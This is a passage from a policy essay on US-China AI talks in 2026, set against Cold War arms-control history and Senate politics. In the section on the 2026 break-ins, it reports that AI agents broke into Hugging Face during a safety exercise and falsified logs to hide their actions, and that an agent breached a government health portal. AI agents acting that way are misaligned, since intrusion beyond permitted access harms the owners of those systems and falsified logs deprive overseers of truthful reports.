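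The Senate voted on the nuclear test ban in October 1999 without any of this preparation. Kyl had spent months quietly gathering opponents. Byron Dorgan, a North Dakota Democrat who did not know this, threatened to stay on the Senate floor "like a potted plant" until the treaty got a hearing. Lott then offered a vote within days, and the Democrats accepted before they had counted their support. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking to postpone the vote, but a few opponents refused, and the treaty lost by 48 votes to 51. Only four Republicans voted for it. Bower thinks some of the others wanted to punish Clinton, whom the Senate had failed to remove from office that February.

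The test ban failed even though Clinton had promised his own safeguards, including billions of dollars a year for the weapons laboratories. Pete Domenici, a Republican from New Mexico, which has two of those laboratories, still voted against the treaty. Clinton had offered the money without getting a senator's commitment in return, so no influential Republican was bound to vouch for the ban. Such concessions apparently have to secure a particular person's public support before the vote.

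Large majorities of the public favoured both treaties, but senators could ignore public opinion because few voters chose a candidate based on such issues. We therefore cannot infer how senators would vote on an agreement with China from polls showing support for AI safety rules. AI matters more to voters in 2026 than test bans did in 1999, but they may be paying attention to disputes over jobs or chips rather than safety agreements.

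### Treaty, statute or executive agreement

A president can leave a treaty fairly easily, even one that two-thirds of the Senate approved. In 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit by senators against Carter for ending the defence treaty with Taiwan without asking them. Presidents since then have treated the decision to leave as theirs alone. George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001 and left the 1972 treaty on missile defences, which the Senate had approved by 88 votes to 2.

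An agreement can last for years without legislative approval. The United States and the Soviet Union said they would respect the limits in SALT II, and Washington broadly did so until Reagan abandoned them in 1986.

| Form | Who can end it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | In practice the president, after any notice the text requires | Missile defence treaty, 1972 to 2002 |
| Statute | Congress, by passing another law | Ban on leaving NATO without Congress, since 2023 |
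| Executive agreement | The president | Moscow hotline, since 1963; Iran nuclear deal, abandoned in 2018 |

A statute is the hardest of the three to undo. In 2023 Congress passed one forbidding any president to leave NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a new law. Even with a statute in place, a president who dislikes a programme may leave posts empty and send nobody to the meetings.

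The two executive agreements in the table had the same legal form, but the hotline has lasted more than sixty years and the Iran deal lasted less than three. The hotline costs little and concedes nothing, so opponents have never had much reason to attack it. The Iran deal became an issue in a presidential campaign. An agreement's survival seems to depend more on whether a successor has promised to end it than on how the first president approved it.

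The AI incident channel resembles the hotline in this respect, but a short statute would still help. It could create the American office that runs the channel, fund its staff, and require a yearly report to Congress. This would address the staffing problem that Asia Society blamed for the end of the Geneva talks, and give the committees that oversee the office some reason to keep it. Testing exchanges would need more protection, because an opponent could attack them as a gift to Chinese developers.

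### Restrictions written in advance

Congress can also limit cooperation before anyone proposes it. Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican and critic of China's human rights record, chaired the House subcommittee that writes NASA's budget. In April 2011 he added the Wolf Amendment, which restricts spending by NASA and the White House science office on work with China and stops NASA from hosting official Chinese visitors at its sites.

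The White House tested the clause within a month, when the director of its science office met Chinese officials at talks in Washington that May. The Justice Department argued that Congress could not use its control of spending to dictate whom the president sends to conduct diplomacy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that the science office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the talks, but no court settled the disagreement.

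NASA officials have sometimes been stricter than the law. In 2013 they barred Chinese scientists from a conference on distant planets at a NASA centre in California, and several American astronomers said they would stay away in protest. Wolf told NASA that his amendment did not apply to a meeting of scientists from many countries, and the agency reversed the ban. The law's exceptions can work when officials want to use them. In 2023 NASA certified to Congress that American scientists could safely apply to study Moon rocks that a Chinese probe had brought back.

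Wolf left Congress in January 2015, and lawmakers have kept renewing his clause under presidents of both parties. It survives partly because staff draft each spending act from the previous year's text. Keeping the clause takes no effort, while removing it would require a member to propose doing China a favour. Supporters of cooperation have no similar clause that carries over from year to year.

The Wolf Amendment does not cover the Treasury, so Scott Bessent can lead AI talks with China without breaching it. It does not cover the Commerce Department either, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to supply much of the expertise for comparing tests. But the subcommittees that write the amendment also write the Commerce Department's budget, and could extend the ban to the center by adding a few words.

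Members of Congress have proposed much broader limits for AI. In January 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China and bar Americans from doing AI research there or with Chinese organisations. It did not become law that year. In September 2025 the House added a measure to the annual defence bill that would have denied federal research money to scientists who worked with certain Chinese institutions. Universities objected, and negotiators from the two chambers dropped it in December but kept new limits on American investment in Chinese AI. The chip-tracking bills of 2026 are part of the same effort.

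These measures would restrict some degrees of cooperation more than others. None of them would stop an official from calling Beijing about an accident. Hawley's bill would make joint research nearly impossible, and it might also apply to a company that helped Chinese specialists design a safety test. A sponsor of cooperation would do well to first propose a narrower ban that forbids sharing model weights and training methods but expressly permits warnings and talks about testing. Members who want to be on record against helping China could then vote for a restriction that still allows the useful work.

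### What senators said about the 2026 talks

On 23 September 2026, the day before Trump and Xi were due to meet, 17 senators wrote to Trump in support of AI talks with China and asked him to hold them at the highest level. Their letter, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, asked for much more than an incident channel. The senators wanted the two sides to discuss standards for developing and testing models, monitoring, human control of autonomous systems, and technological verification of any agreement. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, signed the letter. Seventeen senators are a start, but blocking a treaty takes 34 votes and approving one takes 67 if every senator votes.

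Among Republicans, Steve Daines of Montana praised the summit, which he thought had brought stability to a relationship that was "too big to fail", the Indian news agency IANS reported. He also insisted that the United States must keep leading in AI. His praise should do little to persuade a doubtful colleague, because he worked in China for Procter & Gamble in the 1990s, has long favoured contact with Beijing and would probably have welcomed the summit whatever it produced. James Lankford of Oklahoma, who told Semafor in May that some kind of international agreement was needed, is a more promising endorser. He sits on the intelligence committee and often criticises China's treatment of religious believers.

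Most of the attacks in September were about other subjects. Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, said that Trump was "giving away the store to China", but his examples were unmet Chinese promises to buy farm goods and restrictions on rare-earth minerals. Chuck Schumer accused Trump of handing China the technology to win the AI race, but he was referring to chip sales. Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, complained that while Xi was in the country, Republicans had blocked a resolution against Chinese intimidation of critics abroad. Senators of both parties, including Lankford, asked Trump to press for the release of imprisoned pastors.

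Only Richard Blumenthal's warning in May about theft was aimed at the AI talks themselves. That is some comfort to the talks' supporters, but Bessent and the trade representative run them alongside the trade talks, so a senator angry about soybeans or prisoners has a reason to vote against the whole package. Separate officials and meetings would give the AI talks some distance from those disputes.

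It is less clear whether Trump has a hawk's advantage. He is a Republican, and his officials stress the rivalry. Mint reported that Bessent said in November that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences on AI. According to Sputnik, he also said they should show how great powers can combine competition with responsible leadership. But in the model, the advantage comes from what the president would lose if the rival cheated, and party is only a rough guide to that. Trump approved sales of H200 chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. A senator who thinks Trump would trade security for money, or for a successful summit, can't infer much from his signature on an agreement. Democrats have been making this argument, and some Republicans who want tighter chip controls seem to partly agree.

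If Trump did ask Congress to approve something larger, he might therefore need an endorser, and perhaps a concession to win votes. The natural concession would be tighter chip controls, which members of both parties already want. Kreps and colleagues found that Moscow did not object when Carter and Obama promised more weapons to win votes for their treaties. But chip controls are Beijing's main grievance, so the concession that would win over the most senators is also the most likely to drive China out of the deal. Money for military AI, testing staff, or protecting American laboratories against theft would provoke Beijing less. Protection against theft would also address Blumenthal's concern.

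An AI deal would also need a senator whom others trust on the subject. The Senate has long had such specialists on nuclear weapons. The closest equivalents on AI are Schumer, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who together organised a series of closed briefings for senators in 2023. Schumer is too partisan to reassure Republicans, so one of the other three would have to take the role. An observer group for the SI Dialogue, modelled on the 1985 group, would let them vouch for the talks from direct knowledge.

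### A Democratic Congress from January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November. They took seven Senate seats from Republicans, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Democrats win US Congress in midterm rout of Trump* (2026), and should hold about 54. A treaty needs 67 votes if every senator votes, so about thirteen Republicans would have to support it, the same number who voted for New START.

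The elections did not interrupt the talks, and Trump met Xi in Shenzhen sixteen days later. The new members take office on 3 January, but the president keeps his executive authority over trade and foreign policy, as UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026) notes. Everything the two governments have agreed on AI so far depends on that authority. On election night Trump promised to veto bills from a Democratic Congress, CityNews' *Democrats win U.S. Senate, ending Republican dominance* (2026) reported. A law to protect the dialogue would therefore need his support or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

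Democrats will have other means of influence. Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, where she could hold hearings on what Bessent has offered to exchange. Wyden is in line to chair the Finance Committee, which oversees the Treasury and the trade representative and so can question the two officials who run the AI talks. Susan Collins, the Maine Republican who chairs the Appropriations Committee, lost her seat, and a Democrat will take over the committee, which decides each year whether to keep the Wolf Amendment. Democrats have also promised to investigate senior officials. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN expects AI regulation to be one of the fights in the new Congress (*Midterm power shift sets up new policy battles in US Congress*, 2026).

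This arrangement has worked before. In 1972, 1988 and 1990, Senates with Democratic majorities approved Republican presidents' arms agreements with no more than five votes against. The president's party trusted him, and most Democrats wanted arms control. But the parties were much less hostile to each other then. Many Democrats now have a motive to deny the president a victory, and in the model a senator who gains from doing so behaves just like a more hawkish one.

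The 17 senators asked in their letter for a formal agreement with verification, so they can hardly object to Trump's negotiating one. They can still say that he settled for too little or that he traded chips for it, and he could answer the second charge more easily if he kept chip sales out of the deal. A Democratic president elected in 2028 would face the dove's problem again. If Trump obtained a vote in Congress before then, Republicans who had supported the agreement would find it harder to call the same arrangement a surrender.

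## Using the period after a crisis

In ordinary times, few politicians gain anything from spending months briefing senators and bargaining for their votes on a deal with a rival. A frightening event can temporarily change that, opening a "crisis window" in which cooperation is easier to approve.

The argument for using the period after a crisis depends on a sequence of steps. An event frightens people, including some who had never thought about the danger. Opposition weakens because it is awkward to argue against a precaution when people have just seen the need for it. Officials who want to show that they are acting pick up a proposal that somebody has already drafted, and the two governments sign before the public loses interest. Any of these steps can fail. The event may frighten people without changing any votes, or nobody may have a draft ready.

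The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of such moments in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three mostly separate streams: the problems people notice, the solutions specialists are working on, and the political mood. A policy window opens when advocates can join the three, and it rarely stays open for long. In his account, specialists have usually had their solution for years and are waiting for a problem to attach it to. Kingdon was studying domestic policy, where one government decides. A deal with a rival needs a window in both capitals at once, and an event that opens a window in one capital can close it in the other.

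A ready draft matters because the longer a negotiation lasts, the more chances there are for an unrelated quarrel to end it. Suppose that in each month after a crisis there is a 10% chance that something else, such as a spy scandal or a military clash, makes the deal impossible. A negotiation that takes eight months then has a 43% chance of reaching a signature (0.9⁸). If a ready draft cuts it to five months, the chance rises to 59%. A two-year negotiation has an 8% chance. The 10% is invented, and the real risk changes with the state of relations.

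### Eight months from Cuba to the hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington and Moscow could not exchange messages quickly enough. A letter that Nikita Khrushchev sent on 26 October took about twelve hours to reach John F. Kennedy. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled giving his coded cables to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. When Khrushchev decided to withdraw the missiles on 28 October, he had this announced on Moscow radio to save time.

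The two governments signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963, nearly eight months after the crisis. The idea was older than the crisis. Jess Gorkin, editor of the American Sunday magazine *Parade*, had campaigned for a direct line since 1960, and American negotiators had proposed better emergency communications in Geneva in the spring of 1962. But they had made the proposal part of a plan for general disarmament that had no chance of success. In December 1962 the United States offered a shorter list of measures, and the following April the Soviet Union agreed to the direct line without waiting for the rest. The crisis had persuaded both governments to separate the hotline from general disarmament.

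Kennedy set up the hot line by executive agreement, which needed no vote, but Republicans still accused his administration of softness. Their 1964 platform complained that the administration had opened a hot line with "a sworn enemy" before doing so with a friend, and compared its policy to Munich. By then the line had been working for almost a year. Later Republican presidents kept it, and Richard Nixon's government agreed with Moscow in 1971 to add satellite links.

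### Chernobyl and the reactor experts

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions in Vienna. One requires states to warn others promptly of an accident that could spread radiation across a border, and the other sets the terms on which states ask for and give help.

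They could move this fast because most of the work had already been done. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the agency had looked into binding rules, but governments did not want them, so it published voluntary guidelines on assistance in 1984 and on warnings in 1985. In the summer of 1986 government experts turned the guidelines into treaty texts in about four weeks.

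The contrast between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl is good evidence that a crisis can change what governments will sign, since the agency and the subject were the same in both cases. Three Mile Island released little radiation and harmed no other country, while fallout from Chernobyl led to restrictions on farms as far away as Wales. The change of Soviet leader also helped. In his first televised speech about Chernobyl, on 14 May, Mikhail Gorbachev proposed an international warning system.

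Direct cooperation between American and Soviet reactor specialists took much longer. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Melting Ice with the Peaceful Atom*, NRC historian Thomas Wellock writes that the two countries exchanged information on reactor safety during the Cold War until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The discussions restarted at the summit between Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev in November 1985, five months before Chernobyl, so the accident cannot have revived them.

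The Chernobyl accident made the talks more urgent. After the first meetings following the accident, the Soviet official Andronik Petrosyants said he hoped the two sides had "broken the ice of mistrust". Yet when an NRC team toured Soviet plants in March 1987, including two undamaged reactors at Chernobyl, the Soviet experts were not eager to discuss formal cooperation and agreed only to talk again. US military representatives strongly opposed the negotiations. Carol Kessler, who worked for the NRC and the State Department, remembered an officer standing on a chair at an interagency meeting to tell his colleagues that they were ruining their grandchildren's lives.

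By the spring of 1987, fear after Chernobyl was evidently not enough on its own to overcome Soviet reluctance and American suspicion. The talks gained momentum because Reagan and Gorbachev, who already wanted better relations, supported them, and most of what followed depended on that support. In December 1987 the two leaders called for an agreement on reactor safety, and their officials signed one on the second anniversary of the accident. It set up ten working groups on regulation, operations, research and radiation protection. The NRC soon made similar agreements with other Soviet-bloc countries, and the contacts continued after communism ended.

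### Events that shut the window

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was unrelated to reactors, but it stopped the reactor exchanges for about six years and ended the SALT II treaty's chances of ratification in the Senate. American and Soviet specialists were therefore out of official contact for most of the time between the invasion and Chernobyl. Nobody can say whether more contact would have prevented the explosion.

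On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace near Sakhalin. All 269 people on board died, including Larry McDonald, a Democratic congressman from Georgia. Moscow first denied knowing what had happened and then claimed that the plane had been spying. Reagan called it a crime against humanity. He suspended talks on new consulates and cultural exchanges, let an agreement on transport cooperation lapse, and ordered Aeroflot, the Soviet airline, to close its American offices.

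But some cooperation continued during the freeze. Reagan kept his negotiators at the arms talks in Geneva, and the Soviets walked out that November over the arrival of new American missiles in Europe. In July 1984 the two governments agreed to add fax machines to the hotline. A year later the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union agreed to set up direct communications between their air traffic controllers in the North Pacific, a link that might have saved the airliner. The shootdown did lead to a safety measure, but only after almost two years and a change of Soviet leadership.

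### Fellow victim or culprit

One explanation for the difference is that cooperation becomes easier when people see the rival as a fellow victim and harder when they see it as the culprit. Chernobyl and Afghanistan fit this well, but the missile crisis does not, because the hotline followed even though most Americans blamed Khrushchev for secretly putting missiles in Cuba.

| Event | Soviet part in it, as most Americans saw it | What Moscow did next | What happened to cooperation |
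|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Deliberate, though neither leader wanted the war it might have caused | Withdrew the missiles | A hotline and a partial test ban within a year |
| Afghanistan, 1979 | Deliberate | Stayed until 1989 | Reactor exchanges stopped for about six years |
| Korean airliner, 1983 | Deliberate, or reckless | Denied it, then blamed the airliner | Washington suspended several talks, then joined an air traffic agreement in 1985 |
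| Chernobyl, 1986 | Careless and secretive, but its own people suffered most | Hid it for two days, then explained it at length | Two conventions in five months and a joint memorandum in two years |

Whether the rival government wanted the event to happen seems to matter more than whether Americans blamed it, since they blamed Moscow to some degree for all four events. Khrushchev did not want a nuclear war and Gorbachev did not want a reactor to explode, so each had his own reasons to keep an agreement meant to prevent a repeat. The occupation of Afghanistan was Soviet policy, and no warning system would have changed it.

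The airliner falls between these cases, and people's interpretation of it mattered as much as the facts. Within weeks, American intelligence analysts thought the Soviet air defence forces had probably not known the plane was civilian, which would make the shootdown a dreadful mistake rather than a massacre. But Reagan had already called it a massacre, and Moscow's lies made his version easy to believe. After Chernobyl, by contrast, a Soviet delegation spent a week in Vienna in August 1986 describing the accident to foreign experts in unexpected detail, although it played down the flaws in the reactor's design. That candour probably made it easier to sign the conventions that followed shortly afterwards.

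### What the 2026 break-ins changed

In July 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the break-in happened during a safety exercise and that the agents falsified logs to hide their actions. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal, and at least one other laboratory disclosed breaches of its own. On 25 September, about ten weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, the United States and China announced the incident channel.

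The AI talks were already planned before the break-in, though they look like a quick response to it. Trump and Xi had agreed on an intergovernmental dialogue in May, two months earlier. The Singapore news site AsiaOne connects the May discussions with a different scare. Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software, and the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to repair theirs. Bessent attributed the talks to the American lead in AI, as *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) reported at the time. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in that lead gives him more room to approve the talks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Both explanations are close to the opposite of the crisis argument, in which fear makes cooperation possible.

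The subject of the talks changed over the summer. In May Bessent talked about keeping the models away from non-state actors. By September, Stanciuc notes, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei was reporting that the Americans intended to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agents, and to ask laboratories on both sides to share information about threats. On 20 September Bessent proposed what Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, calls a "notification mechanism", and five days later the two governments announced the channel.

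Such a channel would handle events like agents breaking into other people's computers, so the break-ins probably helped to put it at the top of the list. The idea already existed, as Kingdon would expect. A 2026 China Focus essay, which doesn't mention Hugging Face and cites nothing later than April, had proposed a working-level notification channel for AI used in military command systems, modelled on Cold War hotlines.

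The incidents also seem to have increased pressure on the White House. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026), published a week before the summit, reported that a growing sense of urgency had pushed the administration to seek a breakthrough. But Trump's team was still divided over whether to negotiate with China at all, and senior officials doubted that anyone could enforce or verify an agreement. The article also reported that parts of the administration, alarmed by frontier models, had over the summer come to support a loose federal framework for releasing them. The alarm about Mythos began before July, so some of that change may have had nothing to do with OpenAI's agents.

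Beijing also had fears about AI. The minister of state security published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's control, and an American official told the Los Angeles Times that it accurately reflected private thinking inside Xi's government. The official was anonymous and may have wanted the talks to succeed, but the warning was public. It suggests that cooperation was politically possible in both capitals, although the two governments did not necessarily fear the same thing.

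Trade could explain the communication channel without the incidents. The tariff truce between the two countries and China's suspension of its export controls on rare earths were both due to end on 10 November, so each side wanted a calm summit with results to announce, and a channel was an easy result to achieve.

The SI Dialogue would probably have gone ahead without the break-ins, since the leaders had promised it and the officials had a meeting planned. The incident channel is more doubtful, because without a recent case to point to, the two governments might well have agreed only to keep talking, as they had in May. The incidents had no visible effect on whether to slow AI development. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 16 September that the administration was open to discussing "shared risks" with China but flatly rejected calls from the industry to slow down.

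Frightened legislators may also prefer measures that don't require a rival's cooperation. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on the danger of humans losing control to AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, shared it and called for Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, saying that this "can't wait until 2027", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The quoted passage concerns only American laboratories. Supporters of talks with China can't assume that public alarm about AI will lead people to support them.

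### If the agents had been Chinese

The Hugging Face agents were American, and the known victims were an American company and an allied government. Because nobody in Washington could blame Beijing and Beijing had no injury to complain about, it was unusually easy for both governments to treat the break-ins as a shared problem.

An attack across the Pacific would be much harder to handle. Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagined AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and found it unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway", as The Straits Times quotes him. This would be harder than after Chernobyl, when nobody thought the Soviet Union had blown up its own reactor to harm other countries. A Chinese agent inside an American power company would look the same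 for at least the first few hours whether it had escaped from a laboratory or been sent by an intelligence service.

American officials already talk about Chinese models in terms of competition. In the interview where Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed on human control of military decisions, he also said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, The Straits Times reported. A serious Chinese accident would give that argument a vivid example, and members of Congress who want tighter chip controls would have bills ready.

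The scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026 shows how quickly that can happen. China was suspected of espionage and chip smuggling, and within days of Huang's resignation the Commerce Department restricted the rental of American computing power to Chinese companies. The rule covers data centres abroad and is unlikely to have been written in a week, so officials had probably been preparing it already. A crisis gives governments as good an opportunity to adopt a prepared restriction as a prepared agreement, and they can usually adopt the restriction faster because it doesn't need the rival's consent.

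Yet the scandal did not stop the AI talks. Bessent said that it did not come up when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where Xi greeted Trump at the airport with a hug. According to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Beijing was trying to protect its relationship with Trump because it saw that divisions in his administration were driving the new curbs. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the meeting the friendliest of the year but warned that the affair could still cause a major escalation over technology. Two leaders who want calm can apparently keep talks going through a scandal, as Reagan kept his negotiators in Geneva in 1983. However, chip smuggling is a far less frightening thing to blame on a rival than a disabled hospital network.

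Whether a Chinese accident helped or hurt cooperation would depend heavily on the first day or two. If Beijing warned Washington before the damage became public, an American president could describe it as an accident that the channel had helped to contain. If American investigators found the source first and Beijing denied it, the president and the channel's critics in Congress would be in the position Reagan was in during September 1983, when Moscow at first denied shooting down a Korean airliner. This is a reason to have the channel working before an accident happens.

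### Fast deals and thin ones

Critics of crisis diplomacy argue that governments in a hurry sign agreements with little substance. The agreements that followed Chernobyl and the missile crisis give this view some support, and the 2026 channel gives it more.

| Event | Agreement | Time between them | What the text settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis | Hotline, June 1963 | Nearly 8 months | The cable route, a backup radio link and the equipment at each end |
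| Chernobyl | Two accident conventions, September 1986 | 5 months | What a state must report and to whom, but no figure for how serious a release must be |
| Chernobyl | US-Soviet reactor safety memorandum, April 1988 | 2 years | Ten working groups and their subjects |
| Hugging Face break-in | Incident channel, September 2026 | About 10 weeks | That a channel would exist |

The accident conventions do not require a state to report an accident with a nuclear weapon, although the nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily. The conventions also left out the safety of the power plants themselves. A treaty on plant safety might prevent the next accident, but governments did not adopt one until 1994. The United States did not ratify either accident convention until 1988.

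The hotline agreement was also modest, but its negotiators had settled the details. The text named the cities the cable would pass through (London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki), and the line was running about ten weeks after the signature. By contrast, nearly seven weeks after the September summit, Bessent described the incident channel only as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The paper also reported that Stephen Wu, the founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, asked what would count as an incident (a stolen model or a market crash, for example) and who would answer at each end. The published texts do not cover either point.

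Trump did not seem troubled by this. After meeting Xi on 19 November, he said it was good to have safety measures, at least on a minimal basis. When a reporter asked what that meant, he said the two had not discussed definitions, according to *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* on the Czech news site iDNES.cz.

Haste only partly explains why the agreement is so thin. By late November, two months after the summit, the two governments still had not published a definition. They may disagree about what counts, or each may prefer to decide case by case whether to tell the other. A thin agreement can still grow if officials have a duty to keep working on it. The 1988 memorandum gave specialists in both countries regular work to do together. Neither government has announced comparable working groups for AI. The next obvious occasion to do so is the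 G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time this year.

### Preparing without waiting

The more serious moral objection is that if cooperation depends on a frightening event, its supporters are in effect waiting for people to get hurt. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, predicts that military AI mistakes will go on killing people "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", as quoted by VOA. He wants governments to work out how an AI error could start or prolong a war before a catastrophe happens. An accident with frontier AI might also be too large to learn from. The rest of the world survived Chernobyl with little difficulty, but it might not survive the first serious AI accident as easily.

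Waiting also has a drawback when nothing goes wrong. The China Focus essay describes the present as a "window" because it argues that rules are easier to agree on now than they will be once models have spread through foreign markets and open-weight releases. It counts about two dozen organisations working at the frontier in the two countries, most of them close to their governments. The essay doesn't measure how fast models are spreading, but its basic point is sound, since the two governments can't call in everyone who has downloaded a model the way they can call in twenty chief executives.

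Governments can plan how to use a crisis before it happens. In 1984 and 1985 the IAEA published voluntary guidelines because governments had refused anything stronger, and a year later those guidelines became the draft of a treaty. An American office could write similar guidelines for AI without Beijing's agreement or a vote in Congress. They would state which incidents the office would report, who would send the message and how quickly, and what evidence it would include to show that an intrusion was not an attack. If China published its own version, the two sides would learn where they disagree before a crisis forced them to find out.

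They could also prepare for events that end the opportunity for cooperation. VOA reports that Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful in periods of heightened tension, and the history of the Moscow hotline supports this view. The hotline stayed open after the invasion of Afghanistan and the shooting down of the Korean airliner, while Washington suspended the exchanges that involved visits, budgets and handshakes. Specialists' meetings on AI testing would probably be among the first things an angry president cancelled. If the incident channel has its own staff and legal basis, he can cancel the meetings without closing the channel.

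## Which of these lessons carry over to frontier AI

The Moscow hotline is an attractive model for the AI incident channel because it worked through every freeze in relations. But the governments at its two ends owned all the weapons they were worried about. If an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company, the White House may have to learn of it from the private laboratory that built the agent. The other historical successes also depended on circumstances that may not hold for frontier AI.

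### Conditions behind the earlier successes

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examines whether states in past arms control agreements wanted a limit and whether they could keep one. Whether they wanted one depended on a weapon's military value compared with how horrible it seemed, for example because it killed indiscriminately. Whether they could keep one depended on how clear the terms were, whether they could comply and check that others did, and how many countries had to take part. Most US-China proposals on AI would involve sharing information rather than limiting weapons, so they need a somewhat different list of conditions, and the historical cases suggest six.

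| Condition | Case where it mattered | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The helpful part could be separated from the dangerous part | Coded locks for nuclear weapons, 1962–63 | True of warnings and procedures, doubtful for tests of dangerous abilities |
| Governments owned the technology | Withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | False in the United States, only partly true in China |
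| Outsiders could see compliance | Ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, 1963 | True of large data centres, false of the work done inside them |
| The technology changed slowly compared with the deal | Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974–90 | False |
| The thing shared was not the main source of advantage | Aid for destroying Soviet warheads, 1991 | True of warnings, false of know-how for building models |
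| Respected legislators could vouch for the deal | Nunn and Lugar, 1991 | Candidates exist, but nobody has tested them |

Separating the helpful part is hardest when a government wants the dangerous ability for itself. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, calls frontier AI safety the nearest equivalent of the superpowers' shared wish to avoid an accidental nuclear launch. But he adds that many dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown software flaws or recruiting spies with very persuasive messages, also have military or intelligence value, and that neither country is likely to give them up. A coded lock does not make a warhead less useful to its owner, but a model that refuses to attack computer networks is less useful to an intelligence agency. The two governments can therefore cooperate fairly easily against accidents and terrorists, but much less easily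 on abilities their own agencies use.

Private ownership matters because a president who can order warheads out of service cannot order a company's engineers to a meeting in Shenzhen. Washington can stop a company quickly. Its export order on Fable 5 led Anthropic to withdraw the model from all users within days of its release. By mid-July, according to Brookings, officials had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. The government has much less power to make a company write up an accident or explain its testing methods. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, expect private companies to keep pushing AI forward whatever governments do, whereas states controlled and funded nuclear technology in its first decades.

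Beijing has more influence over its companies, but local officials can fail to carry out central orders. During China's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, officials in some provinces under-reported emissions to protect local factories, until the central government sent its own inspectors. Officials proud of their province's AI company might hide a serious accident in the same way.

Compliance is also harder to see with AI than with nuclear weapons, because nuclear tests and missile deployments were visible from abroad. The November understanding on military AI is an extreme case, since an outsider who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether a person or a program ordered it. Controlling AI chips also disrupts a great deal of industry, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe think that controlling the nuclear supply chain disrupted relatively little.

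Because AI changes quickly, an agreement that names the responsible officials and obliges them to revise the details regularly should stay useful longer than one that fixes a number. A limit of 150 kilotons meant the same in 1990 as in 1974, but a limit on the computing power used to train a model would lose its meaning as developers learned to do more with less. Suppose, for illustration, that the same result needs half as much computing power each year. After three years, a cap agreed today would allow a model that would now need eight times the permitted amount. Ratification can also be slow compared with AI development. The Senate took more than eight months after the signing to approve New START, and measures of what AI models can do now change substantially within one session of Congress. Openly published models trail the best closed ones by months, so an ability that only a few American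 laboratories have when a negotiation begins may be available to download before a committee votes.

Additional nuclear weapons also brought little advantage once a country could be sure of retaliating after a surprise attack. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which AI's strategic value would level off like this. Trump seems to agree. He said on 20 November that "Whoever wins SI wins", as Global Times reported. An official who believes this will regard even a small gain for China as serious. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told a panel covered by VOA that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Sharing would be easier if the American lead were very large, and there would be less to protect if it had disappeared, so the present gap is probably the hardest one for a politician who wants to share anything.

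Finally, senators who vouched for nuclear deals could question generals and weapons scientists who worked for the government. But most people who understand frontier models work for companies that would gain or lose from an agreement. Yaqi Li writes in a China Focus essay that the American researchers who meet Chinese counterparts and the analysts who brief congressional committees move in largely separate professional circles. A senator who wanted to become the Sam Nunn of AI would therefore have fewer disinterested people to learn from. The government's testing centre, CAISI, could fill some of that gap if Congress gave it the staff.

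### The limits of nuclear history

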